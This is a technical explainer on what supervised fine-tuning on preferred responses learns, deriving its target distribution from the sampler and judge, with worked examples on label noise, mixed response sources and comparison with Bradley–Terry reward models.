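# What Supervised Fine-Tuning on Preferred Responses Optimises

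## Preference data, likelihood training and the goals a developer may have

Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses is a way of training a language model from comparisons. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the text that could follow a prompt. Developers first train one on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and the result is fluent but often bad at following instructions. They then collect judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The simplest way to use these judgements is to discard the response that lost each comparison and train the model to imitate the one that won. This needs no reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) and runs on the same software as any other fine-tuning job.

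Each preferred response is the better of two sampled responses, not the best anyone could write. What a model learns from these responses therefore depends on where the pairs came from.

### How a preference dataset comes about

Each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the judge preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe the process that produces these records with four distributions: one for the prompt, one for each response, and one for the label given the prompt and both responses. The developer picks the first three. The fourth depends on where the developer collects the labels, and nobody can set it directly.

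The sampler μ is the distribution that candidate responses are drawn from before any comparison, so μ(y) is the probability of drawing response y. The opponent distribution ν is the distribution of the responses that a given candidate is compared against. If both responses in every pair are drawn independently from μ, then ν equals μ, and Zhang and Ranganath note that open-source datasets often use one source for both. The two can also differ, for instance when a developer compares a model's output with human-written text.

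Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is widely used. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it as 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from a large but unknown language model, with a label marking the one a human preferred. Anyone who trains on the dataset knows that model only through its output. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, print one record, in which a user asks how to get his girlfriend to cook more. The chosen response suggests telling her how much he enjoys her cooking and appreciates the effort, while the rejected one asks whether he has considered creating "more harmonious interactions". The chosen response could be improved, since the label records only that it was preferred to the other one.

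The judge can be a person, but *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also lists language models and simple rules, such as preferring the answer with more upvotes on a question-and-answer site. Judges are inconsistent, and two annotators may disagree about the same pair, so it is natural to describe a judge with a probability. The preference function P(y ≻ y') is the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y'. The notation omits the prompt, which is held fixed. If the judge must pick a side, then P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1, and a response compared with an exact copy of itself wins half the time.

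Averaging the preference function over opponents gives the average win probability of a response:

w(y) = Σ ν(y') P(y ≻ y'), with the sum over all opponents y'.

A mediocre response can have a high w(y) if its opponents are bad enough.

### The loss

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning starts from prompts x that each come with one response y, often the work of a person whom the developer paid to write good answers. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model assigns to y after x. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average of

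−log π(y | x)

over the dataset as small as possible, which is the same as making the responses in the dataset as likely as possible. Hence the name maximum likelihood. A language model produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, and in practice the model learns to predict each next token of the response from what precedes it.

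The method in question changes only the data. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for a record is

−log π(y_w | x).

The rejected response does not appear in the formula, but it still had an effect, because y_w was included in the training set for being preferred over it. Zhang and Ranganath therefore treat the method as a filter followed by maximum likelihood. Jiang and colleagues put it in its own category, separate from reinforcement learning and from methods that train on both responses.

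Every likelihood loss has a target distribution, which a model of unlimited capacity would reach with unlimited data. For the loss on chosen responses, this distribution depends on the sampler that produced the responses, the alternatives they were compared with and the judge that chose between them.

### Early uses

A similar method predates its use on pairs. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI produced davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from 2022, by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly scored model samples. Such scores rate each response on its own. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for comparing methods that learn from feedback, includes a version for pairs called Binary FeedME, which takes a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning and continues that training on the preferred output of each pair.

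Rafailov and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses as a baseline in 2023 and called it Preferred-FT. On summaries of Reddit posts, it did not significantly improve on the model they started from. They also used it to prepare for their own method, which requires a reference model. No suitable one existed for the Anthropic dialogues, so they made one by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the chosen responses. Dong and colleagues began similarly, with one pass over the chosen responses in 112,000 training records. None of these papers presented a model trained only this way as the final product.

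Related methods have been used more widely. In RAFT, the model generates K responses to each prompt, a reward model (a second network that scores responses) ranks them, the developer fine-tunes on the top one, and the cycle repeats until the reward stops rising. With K = 2, one round is the pairwise method with a judge that always picks the higher-scoring response. Meta's developers built much of the fine-tuning data for Llama 3 on the same principle. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they typically sampled between 10 and 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and used a reward model to select the best one. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes pipelines for reasoning models that filter a large number of outputs after reinforcement learning and mix those that pass with existing data, often for a total of around 800,000 samples.

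*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts these methods by where their training responses come from and how their loss treats bad responses. Binary FeedME and Preferred-FT learn from a fixed dataset, whereas RAFT and similar methods keep drawing fresh samples from the model being trained. In all of them, the loss raises the likelihood of selected responses but has no term that lowers the likelihood of bad ones.

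### Rewards, win rates and distances

Most of the theory assumes that a judge's choices reflect a hidden score. Under the Bradley–Terry model each response has a reward r(y), and

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

The strength of a response is the exponential of its reward, s(y) = exp(r(y)). In terms of strengths the same rule reads

P(y ≻ y') = s(y) / (s(y) + s(y')).

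Under the Luce choice rule, which extends the model to several candidates, the judge picks each candidate with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the set. Only the ratios of strengths matter, so doubling every strength, or equivalently adding a constant to every reward, does not change the choice probabilities.

This assumption is stronger than it looks, and real judges may not satisfy it. It requires that a judge who favours one response over a second, and the second over a third, also favours the first over the third. It also requires that the first two preference probabilities determine the third. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if a first response beats a second with probability 0.6 and the second beats a third with probability 0.7, the first must beat the third with probability about 0.778.

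The win rate of model π against model π' is the probability that the judge prefers a response from the first to a response from the second, averaged over prompts. For one prompt it is

Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'), with the sum over all pairs (y, y').

A model's win rate against itself is one half.

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

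It is zero when π and π_ref agree and grows large when π puts weight on responses that π_ref almost never produces. The order of the arguments matters, and Dong and colleagues choose this one because a response that is impossible under the initial model then remains impossible under the new one.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues were proposing when they used Preferred-FT as a baseline. It keeps the rejected response in the loss:

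−log σ( β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] ).

Here π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the model before preference training, and β is a positive constant. Minimising the loss raises the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, both measured against the reference. Training gives more weight to records that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

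### One prompt, three responses

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model.

| Response | Sampler share μ | Strength s | Reward r = ln s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 9 | 2.20 |

A beats B with probability 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 and beats C with probability 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. B beats C with probability 3/(3 + 9) = 0.25. The sampler produces A, the worst response, most of the time and C, the best, rarely, as a model might on a hard question. C usually wins its comparisons, but if both responses in a pair come from the sampler, 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) do not contain C.

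### Five goals

A developer who trains on chosen responses wants a model that is better than the sampler. "Better" can mean at least five things, which require different distributions over A, B and C.

The most direct goal is to maximise expected reward, the average of r(y) over the model's own responses. Dong and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful model reaches the maximum by putting all its probability on the highest-reward response. In the example, that means always answering C, for a reward of 2.20 compared with the sampler's 0.55. Tajwar and colleagues call this unconstrained optimum the ultimate goal of preference fine-tuning.

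The second goal is to maximise the win rate against some fixed opponent. Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation that respects both the judge's preferences and how often each prompt and response occurs must be a win rate, possibly after an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry, expected reward is such an evaluation, because it equals a win rate on the log-odds scale, up to a constant. The two goals then also have the same solution, whoever the opponent is. So the answer is C again, with a win rate against the sampler of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.815. Without Bradley–Terry, the solutions can differ. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, the best response depends on the opponent, and no reward describes the judge correctly.

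Few developers pursue either goal without a brake. They rarely have the true reward, only a model of it, and hard optimisation tends to exploit that model's errors. The usual compromise is the KL-regularised reward objective, which is expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Its optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". With the sampler as reference and β = 1, the products are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, so the optimum gives A, B and C shares of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Always answering C is a poor choice by this standard. It lies 2.30 nats from the sampler, which more than cancels its reward of 2.20, and the untouched sampler scores higher. A smaller β moves the optimum towards C: at β = 0.5 its share is already 0.71.

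Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suggest a goal that does not involve the sampler. They start from an old assumption in psychology, that a person choosing between outcomes has an implicit preference distribution p* and picks y over y' with probability p*(y) / (p*(y) + p*(y')). This is the Bradley–Terry model with p* proportional to strength. They prove that a reward model that perfectly fits such choices recovers p* up to a constant factor. In a one-dimensional simulation with 32,768 random pairs, the learned reward, once exponentiated and normalised, closely matched the distribution used to simulate the choices. A developer could then use p* itself as the model. In the example with responses A, B and C, p* gives them shares of 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13, or about 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69. This equals the KL-regularised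 optimum with β = 1 and a uniform reference over the three responses. It is less clear that a developer should want this, since the model would still answer A one time in thirteen when the judge prefers C to A nine times in ten.

The fifth and most modest goal is the sampler conditioned on winning, which is the distribution of the sampler's responses given that they won their comparison. A developer has this goal if the model's own output would be good enough once the losing responses were removed. This goal depends on the original comparisons, so a different sampler or stronger competing responses would change it even if the judge stayed the same.

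## Deriving the target distribution from the sampler and the judge

A model trained only on the loss on chosen responses can learn only chosen(y), the probability that a record for a given prompt has y as its chosen response. This is the target distribution. When both candidates are drawn independently from the same sampler, it equals 2 μ(y) w(y), where μ(y) is the probability that the sampler produces y and w(y) is the probability that the judge prefers y to another response drawn from the sampler.

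### From the loss to the chosen responses

Fix a prompt. With unlimited data, the average loss of a model π is

L(π) = −Σ chosen(y) log π(y).

Adding and subtracting Σ chosen(y) log chosen(y) splits this into two parts:

L(π) = −Σ chosen(y) log chosen(y) + Σ chosen(y) log[chosen(y) / π(y)].

The first part is the entropy of the chosen responses, which the model cannot affect. The second is KL(chosen ‖ π), so minimising the loss is the same as minimising this divergence. To find its minimum, use the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, which is an equality only at z = 1. Setting z = π(y)/chosen(y) and summing over the responses that occur among the winners gives

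−KL(chosen ‖ π) ≤ Σ chosen(y) [π(y)/chosen(y) − 1] ≤ 0.

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if π(y) = chosen(y) for every response. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses the same fact as the first step in its analysis of image generators that learn from pictures users have picked.

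*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the loss for a single record token by token, with a target that puts probability 1 on the token in the data and 0 on all others. Another record for the same prompt may have a target that puts probability 1 on a different token. No model can match both, so the model minimises the loss over many records by matching the frequencies in the data. With many prompts, the loss averages the divergence over them, and a model of unlimited capacity can fit each prompt separately.

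The distribution of chosen responses is the first argument of this KL divergence, whereas the model is the first argument in the KL-regularised reward objective. KL(chosen ‖ π) is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any response that sometimes wins, so the model has to give some probability to all of them, including the mediocre ones.

The same split works for other logarithmic losses. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies it to DPO, where the model has to fit the preference labels rather than the response frequencies.

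### Two draws from one sampler

Suppose that the developer draws two responses independently from μ and the judge picks one. There are two ways for y to become the chosen response. The first draw can be y and win, which has probability

μ(y) Σ μ(y') P(y ≻ y') = μ(y) w(y),

since the opponent distribution here is μ. Or the second draw can be y and win, which by symmetry has the same probability. Each pair has only one winner, so these events exclude each other and their probabilities add up:

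chosen(y) = 2 μ(y) w(y).

Replacing the probability of winning with the probability of losing gives

rejected(y) = 2 μ(y) (1 − w(y)).

The average of the two is μ(y), because every sampled response is either chosen or rejected. Zhang and Ranganath give the first formula up to a constant factor. Ferbach and colleagues derive a version for larger groups under the Luce choice rule, which reduces to the same expression for two candidates.

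The factor of 2 comes from Bayes' rule. If we pick one of the two draws before looking at the label, it is y with probability μ(y), and it then wins with probability w(y). Averaged over all responses, it wins half the time, since neither draw has an advantage. The sampler's distribution conditioned on winning is therefore μ(y) w(y) divided by 1/2, which is 2μ(y) w(y).

The three-response example allows a check by counting. Of 1,000 pairs, 360 should contain two copies of A, 90 two copies of B and 10 two copies of C. Another 360 pair A with B, 120 pair A with C, and 60 pair B with C. A beats B a quarter of the time and C a tenth of the time, which makes A the chosen response in 360 + 90 + 12 = 462 records. For B the count is 90 + 270 + 15 = 375, and for C it is 10 + 108 + 45 = 163. The formulas give the same shares, by direct calculation:

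| Response | μ | w | chosen = 2μw | rejected = 2μ(1 − w) | chosen/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.738 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.815 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 1.63 |

A is the worst response but the most common one in the target. Of its 462 wins, 360 came against another copy of A.

A response's frequency among the winners is thus a poor guide to its quality. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) addresses the same problem for equaliser settings, which models propose and users select. A setting can be common among the selected ones merely because the models propose it often. The paper therefore divides the density of the selected settings by the density of all proposed settings, which gives the probability of selection up to a constant. For pairs of responses, the corresponding ratio chosen(y)/μ(y)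 is exactly 2w(y). Maximum likelihood on the chosen responses does not divide by μ, so its target still depends on how often the sampler produces each response.

In the example, the sampler has a loss of 1.063 nats and the target has the lowest possible loss, 1.020 nats. A model that answers C 99% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B has a loss of about 4.4 nats, although it beats the sampler in 81% of comparisons.

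### Judges outside the Bradley–Terry model

The derivation assumes that the two draws are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the judge always picks one of them. It does not require responses to have rewards. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) starts from the same set-up, with an arbitrary table of preference probabilities in place of the Bradley–Terry model.

The formula also holds for a cyclic judge. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. With the same sampler as before, w is 0.56 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.59 for C, and the target shares are 0.672, 0.210 and 0.118. If the sampler instead produced all three equally often, every w would be one half and the target would equal the sampler, even though the judge strongly favours one response in every pair.

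The sampler enters the formula twice, as the factor μ(y) and as the source of the opponents in w(y). Under Bradley–Terry, the choice of opponents cannot change the ranking of responses by w, because a response with a higher reward has a higher w against any opponents. In the cyclic example, the ranking does depend on the opponents. C has the highest w when most opponents are A, but A would have the highest if most were B. Combining the preferences of people with different tastes can produce such cycles, even if each person follows Bradley–Terry.

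In voting theory, the average win probability is called the normalised Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses Pew Research Center surveys to study how sensitive this count is to the sampler. The paper calculates whether the ranking of the answer options could change and, if so, how far the sampling distribution would have to move from uniform to change it.

Reward models have a similar weakness, but only when no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences perfectly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting reward then depends on the distribution that the compared responses were sampled from. The chosen-response distribution depends on the sampler even when a perfect fit exists.

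The derivation also holds regardless of why P(y ≻ y') lies between 0 and 1. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a common assumption under which P is the share of a whole population that prefers y, and each label is the opinion of one random member. The paper examines whether real annotators meet this assumption. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended questions, and on some pairs the annotators spread almost evenly over the options. A response whose comparisons all divide people evenly has a w of one half, so its share in the target is the same as in the sampler.

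### How far the target can move

A response can become the chosen one only if at least one of the two draws produced it, which has probability 1 − (1 − μ(y))². If both draws produced it, it is certain to be chosen. Direct calculation then gives, for any response that the sampler can produce,

μ(y)² ≤ chosen(y) ≤ 2μ(y) − μ(y)² < 2μ(y).

So no response can more than double its share. In the example, C goes from 0.10 to 0.163, and a judge who picked C every time it appeared would raise it only to 0.19. Ferbach and colleagues obtain the same cap from their formula, which multiplies the sampler's probability by a factor between 0 and the number of candidates. They describe using a small number of candidates as a form of regularisation, since it keeps the distribution from concentrating on high-reward outputs.

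The bounds also apply to sets of responses, such as all correct answers to a question. If the sampler solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the target's success rate is at most 2 in 1,000, however reliable the judge is. If the sampler solves a problem half the time, a perfectly reliable judge can raise the success rate to 75%.

The cap also limits the KL divergence from the sampler. Substituting the formula for chosen(y) gives

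KL(chosen ‖ μ) = Σ chosen(y) log[2 w(y)] ≤ log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats,

because w(y) is at most 1. The actual value is usually much lower. In the example it is 0.043 nats. If the judge never makes a mistake and the sampler never repeats itself, w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the divergence comes to log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19. These figures are for the whole response, however long it is. For a response of 500 tokens, even the full 0.69 nats would be an average of less than 0.0014 per token.

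A response that the sampler never produces has μ(y) = 0, so its probability in the target is also zero, because annotators can only choose among sampled responses. If none of the sampler's responses to a prompt contains a correct proof, no chosen response will either, however many annotators there are. A real network might still produce a correct proof by generalising from other prompts, even though the target for this prompt gives correct proofs zero probability.

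At the other extreme, the target does not move if w is one half for every response the sampler produces. Ferbach and colleagues prove that under the Luce choice rule, the distribution stays the same only if all of its outputs have equal reward. Without that rule, strong preferences can also cancel out and leave the distribution unchanged, as they do with the cyclic judge.

All of these bounds assume that the two draws are independent. Discarding pairs whose two responses are identical can break this assumption, and a developer might do so because the label on such a pair carries no information. In the example, this removes 460 of every 1,000 pairs. Of the remaining 540, A wins 102, B wins 285 and C wins 153, for shares of 0.19, 0.53 and 0.28. C has nearly tripled its share, and A is no longer the most common response. The formula hardly changes for long free-form answers, where exact repeats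 are rare, but repeats are common when the response is a number or a single word.

### The target's win rate against the sampler

How much better is the target than the sampler? Theorem 5.1 of Zhang and Ranganath, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, answers this exactly for two draws from one sampler:

win rate of the target against μ = 0.5 + 2 Var[w(y)].

Here Var is the variance of w over the sampler's responses to one prompt, and with many prompts one averages it over them. The proof takes a few lines. The win rate of any model against μ is the average of w(y) over that model's responses, so for the target it is

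Σ chosen(y) w(y) = 2 Σ μ(y) w(y)² = 2 E[w²],

where E stands for the average over the sampler. The sampler's win rate against itself is one half, so E[w] = 1/2. The variance is E[w²] − E[w]², which means that E[w²] = Var[w] + 1/4. Doubling this gives the theorem.

In the example, the average of w² is 0.2725 and the variance is 0.0225, so the theorem gives a win rate of 0.545. Direct calculation from the target shares gives the same result: 0.462 × 0.385 + 0.375 × 0.625 + 0.163 × 0.815 = 0.545. Always answering C would win 0.815 of the time, so imitating the winners captures about one seventh of the available improvement.

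Only variance within a prompt matters, because each response competes only with others to the same prompt. A dataset may contain easy prompts that the sampler always answers well and hard ones that it always answers badly, but labels for those prompts produce no gain. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers could improve results by sending annotators responses that vary more in quality.

They also prove that the target's win rate is below 1 whenever the sampler has three or more possible responses to a prompt. A direct calculation lowers this ceiling to 2/3. If we draw three responses from the sampler and the judge compares each pair separately, at most one response can win both of its comparisons, so each has at most a 1/3 probability of doing so. That probability is E[w²], because a response y beats two independent opponents with probability w(y)². The win rate is 2 E[w²], so it is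 at most 2/3.

A judge who never errs and never contradicts himself reaches this ceiling if the sampler never repeats a response. The target is then the better of two draws. A third draw is equally likely to rank first, second or third among the three, so it loses to the better of the first two with probability 2/3. Zhang and Ranganath note that in this noiseless case their theorem agrees with an earlier result for the best of two samples.

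The argument with three responses also offers a way to predict the win rate before any training. When a judge compares three responses in pairs, either one of them wins twice or the results form a cycle. The first outcome has probability 3 E[w²], so the predicted win rate is

2/3 × (1 − share of triples that form a cycle).

In the example, about 18% of triples form a cycle, and the prediction is again 0.545. A judge who tosses a coin produces cycles a quarter of the time, which gives a prediction of 0.5. The three comparisons need separate judgements, for instance from three different annotators, because one person who sees all three pairs may avoid contradictions and so make the prediction too high.

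None of this requires the Bradley–Terry model either. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about win rates, which can be estimated from logged comparisons as long as the data determine the preference probabilities for the relevant pairs of responses.

Zhang and Ranganath compared the theorem with training runs. They trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, on preferences labelled by a judge model instead of humans, and used the same judge to measure the win rate. On the OpenAssistant dataset, the win rate of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses was in line with the prediction. Reinforcement learning on the same preferences has a more ambitious target but fell well short of it.

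### Labels flipped at random

Annotators misread answers and click the wrong button. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the two responses are. The judge's effective preference function is then

P_ε(y ≻ y') = (1 − ε) P(y ≻ y') + ε [1 − P(y ≻ y')].

Rearranging and averaging over opponents gives

w_ε(y) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε) [w(y) − 1/2],

and multiplying by 2μ(y) gives the effect on the target:

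chosen_ε(y) − μ(y) = (1 − 2ε) [chosen(y) − μ(y)].

By the same-sampler formula, random label errors at rate ε shrink the change from the sampler to the target to 1 − 2ε of its original size, without changing its direction. Training on these labels is equivalent to training on a mixture with a fraction 1 − ε of chosen responses and ε of rejected ones. At ε = 1/2, the labels carry no information and the target is the same as the sampler.

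With ε = 0.25, the target shares in the example become 0.531, 0.338 and 0.132, halfway between the sampler and the noiseless target. The win rate against the sampler falls from 0.545 to 0.523. If the evaluation labels are equally noisy, the factor applies a second time and the measured win rate is only 0.511, which a developer could easily mistake for no improvement.

An error rate of 25% may be realistic. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that over 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is inconsistent. They model such noise as a mixture of correct and flipped records with ε below one half. However, some inconsistent labels reflect honest disagreement rather than mistakes. P already includes that disagreement, so shrinking the target again would count it twice.

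Agreement between annotators gives another rough estimate. Suppose that every pair has one correct label and two annotators err independently with probability ε. They agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², and solving for the shrinkage factor gives

1 − 2ε = √(2 × agreement − 1).

In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on close to 80% of 300 sampled items. By this calculation, the target would keep about 77% of its noiseless shift. The language models that labelled the same data agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which would mean keeping at least 89% of the shift. The second figure is less reliable because the formula assumes that errors are independent, and language models may make the same mistakes.

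The error rate can differ between the two labels. If annotators wrongly reject the first response more often than the second, and the order is random, ε is the average of the two rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a similar reduction for methods that learn from both responses. Some flips may be deliberate. *SquareχPO* (2025) points out that random flipping with a known probability is essentially the same as label privacy, in which noise hides each annotator's answer.

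Collecting more data with the same error rate does not undo the shrinkage, because the shrinkage is part of the target, not sampling error. A developer who knows ε can correct for the shrinkage. R-DPO, one of the DPO variants that Fujisawa and colleagues analyse, gives the recorded label a weight of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and the opposite label a weight of −ε/(1 − 2ε). By direct calculation, applying the same weights to the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses recovers the noiseless target. But the second weight is negative, so training on the corrected loss requires the rejected responses and lowers their likelihood.

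Errors that depend on the content of the responses behave differently. Suppose the judge mistakes brevity for carelessness and C is a short answer, so he prefers B to C three times out of four when he should prefer C to B that often. His other judgements are sound. The target shares are then 0.462 for A, 0.405 for B and 0.133 for C. A has exactly the same share as with a sound judge, but the mistake has moved probability from C, the best response, to B, the second best.

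## Accounting for where the rejected responses came from

The formula chosen(y) = 2 μ(y) w(y) applies when both responses in a pair come from the same sampler. If a developer pairs a model's answers with a person's answers, or a large model's answers with a small model's, the target depends on both sources.

### Two sources

Suppose that the first response in each pair comes from μ1 and the second, independently, from μ2. Write w1(y) for the average win probability of y against responses from μ1, and w2(y) for the same quantity against responses from μ2. There are again two ways for y to become the chosen response. The first source can produce it, with probability μ1(y), and it then beats a response from μ2 with probability w2(y). Or the second source can produce it, with probability μ2(y), and it then beats a response from μ1 with probability w1(y). Only one response can win, so the probabilities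 add up:

chosen(y) = μ1(y) w2(y) + μ2(y) w1(y).

Setting μ1 = μ2 = μ gives back the same-sampler formula, which is the only case that Zhang and Ranganath work out.

In the three-response example, let the second source be a strong model that always answers C. Against that answer, the sampler's A wins with probability 0.10, its B with probability 0.25 and its C with probability 0.50. Multiplying these by the sampler's shares of A, B and C gives 0.060, 0.075 and 0.050. The strong model's C wins the remaining 0.815 of comparisons. The target is therefore 0.060 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.050 + 0.815 = 0.865 for C.

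Now suppose the second source is a weak model that always answers A. The sampler's wins contribute 0.300, 0.225 and 0.090 to A, B and C, and the weak model's wins add 0.385 to A. The target becomes 0.685, 0.225 and 0.090. C is the best response and the judge has not changed, yet C's share falls below the 0.10 it had in the sampler. A model that reached this target would beat the sampler in only 47.8% of comparisons, so imitating the winners would produce a model worse than the sampler.

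This happens because half of the responses shown to the judge now come from the weak model. C still gains from the judging, rising from 5% of the combined responses to 9% of the winners, but it starts from a lower base. In general, the average of chosen(y) and rejected(y) is the average of μ1(y) and μ2(y), so the cap from the same-sampler case still holds relative to the combined pool. A response's share of the winners can be at most double its share of that pool.

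Applying the simpler formula to the pool as if it were one sampler gives the wrong answer, because two independent draws from the pool would often come from the same source, while the two responses in an actual pair never do. With the strong model, this method gives C a share of 0.723 instead of 0.865.

### Keeping the wins of one source

A developer who wants to improve the first model without copying the second can keep only the records that the first source won. The target is then

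μ1(y) w2(y) / W, where W = Σ μ1(y) w2(y).

W is the win rate of the first source against the second, and also the fraction of pairs the filter keeps. The second source no longer contributes any text, so it affects the target only through w2(y).

| Second source | Wins kept | Pairs kept | A | B | C | Target's win rate against the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sampler itself | both | 100% | 0.462 | 0.375 | 0.163 | 0.545 |
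| Always C | both | 100% | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.865 | 0.775 |
| Always A | both | 100% | 0.685 | 0.225 | 0.090 | 0.478 |
| Always C | first source only | 18.5% | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.599 |
| Always A | first source only | 61.5% | 0.488 | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.536 |

With the filter, the weak opponent no longer makes the model worse than the sampler, but filtering against it selects less sharply than filtering against a second draw from the sampler. Filtering against the strong opponent selects more sharply, raising C's share from 0.10 to 0.270, more than the doubling that two draws from one sampler allow. Since w2(y) is at most 1, the filtered share of a response can be up to 1/W times its share in μ1, so the filter can change a model more when that model wins less often.

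To get 10,000 training records with this filter, the developer needs about 54,000 comparisons against the strong opponent and about 16,000 against the weak one. The developer also needs to know which source wrote each response. A dataset that records only "chosen" and "rejected" cannot be filtered this way, and computing the two-source target from it requires knowing or estimating the two sources.

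### Very strong and very weak opponents

How far can a developer push this by choosing better opponents? Under the Bradley–Terry model, the filtered target against an opponent of strength t is proportional to

μ1(y) s(y) / (s(y) + t).

Multiplying every term by t leaves the shares unchanged and gives μ1(y) s(y) · t/(s(y) + t). As t grows, the last fraction tends to 1, so the target tends to μ1(y) s(y), normalised. This is because each response's chance of beating a very strong opponent is small and almost proportional to the response's strength. As t shrinks towards zero, every response wins almost every time, so the filter removes almost nothing and the target tends to μ1.

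In the example, the strong limit gives A, B and C shares of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, the same as the KL-regularised optimum with the sampler as reference and β = 1. With an opponent ten times as strong as C, the target is already close to these shares, at 0.260, 0.382 and 0.358, but the sampler wins only 2.5% of the pairs.

This limit holds for any mixture of opponents. If y is stronger than y', the ratio of their win probabilities against any single opponent lies between 1 and s(y)/s(y'), so the ratio of their average win probabilities does too. C is nine times as strong as A, so filtering can multiply C's share relative to A's by at most nine.

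The limits are different when the developer keeps winning responses from both sources. The target then tends to μ2 if the second source is very strong, because that source wins nearly every pair, and to μ1 if it is very weak, because it loses nearly every pair.

The strong limit does not hold when labels contain errors. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random. If the sampler almost never beats its opponent, most of its recorded wins are mistakes, and a mistake is equally likely to favour any response. With an opponent ten times as strong as C, about two thirds of the kept records would be errors, and the target would be 0.493, 0.326 and 0.181. As the opponent gets even stronger, the target approaches the sampler's own distribution. An opponent that always answers C is less extreme and does better at the same error rate, giving 0.388, 0.381 and 0.231. A developer with imperfect labels should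 therefore choose opponents that the sampler sometimes beats.

### A reward model trained on the same pairs

By contrast, a reward model trained on these comparisons recovers the preference distribution p* up to a constant factor if the judge follows the Luce choice rule. Theorem 1 of Dumoulin and colleagues shows that this holds for any distribution q of the pairs that gives every possible pair a positive probability. The two responses can come from different sources or even depend on each other.

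Up to a constant, the loss is an average over pairs, weighted by q, of the KL divergence between the judge's choice probabilities and the predicted ones. The true reward makes this divergence zero for every pair, so it minimises the loss whatever q is.

The theorem does not strictly cover the strong model example, because no pair in it contains both A and B. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a version that does. If some reward fits the judge, a fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces the judge's probabilities for every pair that occurs in the data. In the strong model's data, C's reward is ln 9 above A's and ln 3 above B's, so B's must be ln 3 above A's. The weak model's data give the same three rewards. Supervised fine-tuning on these two datasets gives C a share of 0.865 from one and 0.090 from the other.

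This subtraction works only if a chain of comparisons links the responses. If the judge compares short answers only with short answers and long ones only with long ones, the data do not determine the gap between the two groups. Pukdee and colleagues also find that the connectivity of the comparisons affects how many are needed for a good fit.

Both methods use the same win counts. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives, for each response y,

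μ1(y) ŵ2(y) + μ2(y) ŵ1(y) = chosen(y),

where ŵ1 and ŵ2 are the average win probabilities that the fitted reward predicts. In other words, the best-fitting reward is the one that predicts the right number of wins for every response, given the opponents it faced. Supervised fine-tuning reproduces the number of wins itself. A chess rating differs from a tally of victories in the same way, since the rating allows for how strong a player's opponents were and how many games he played.

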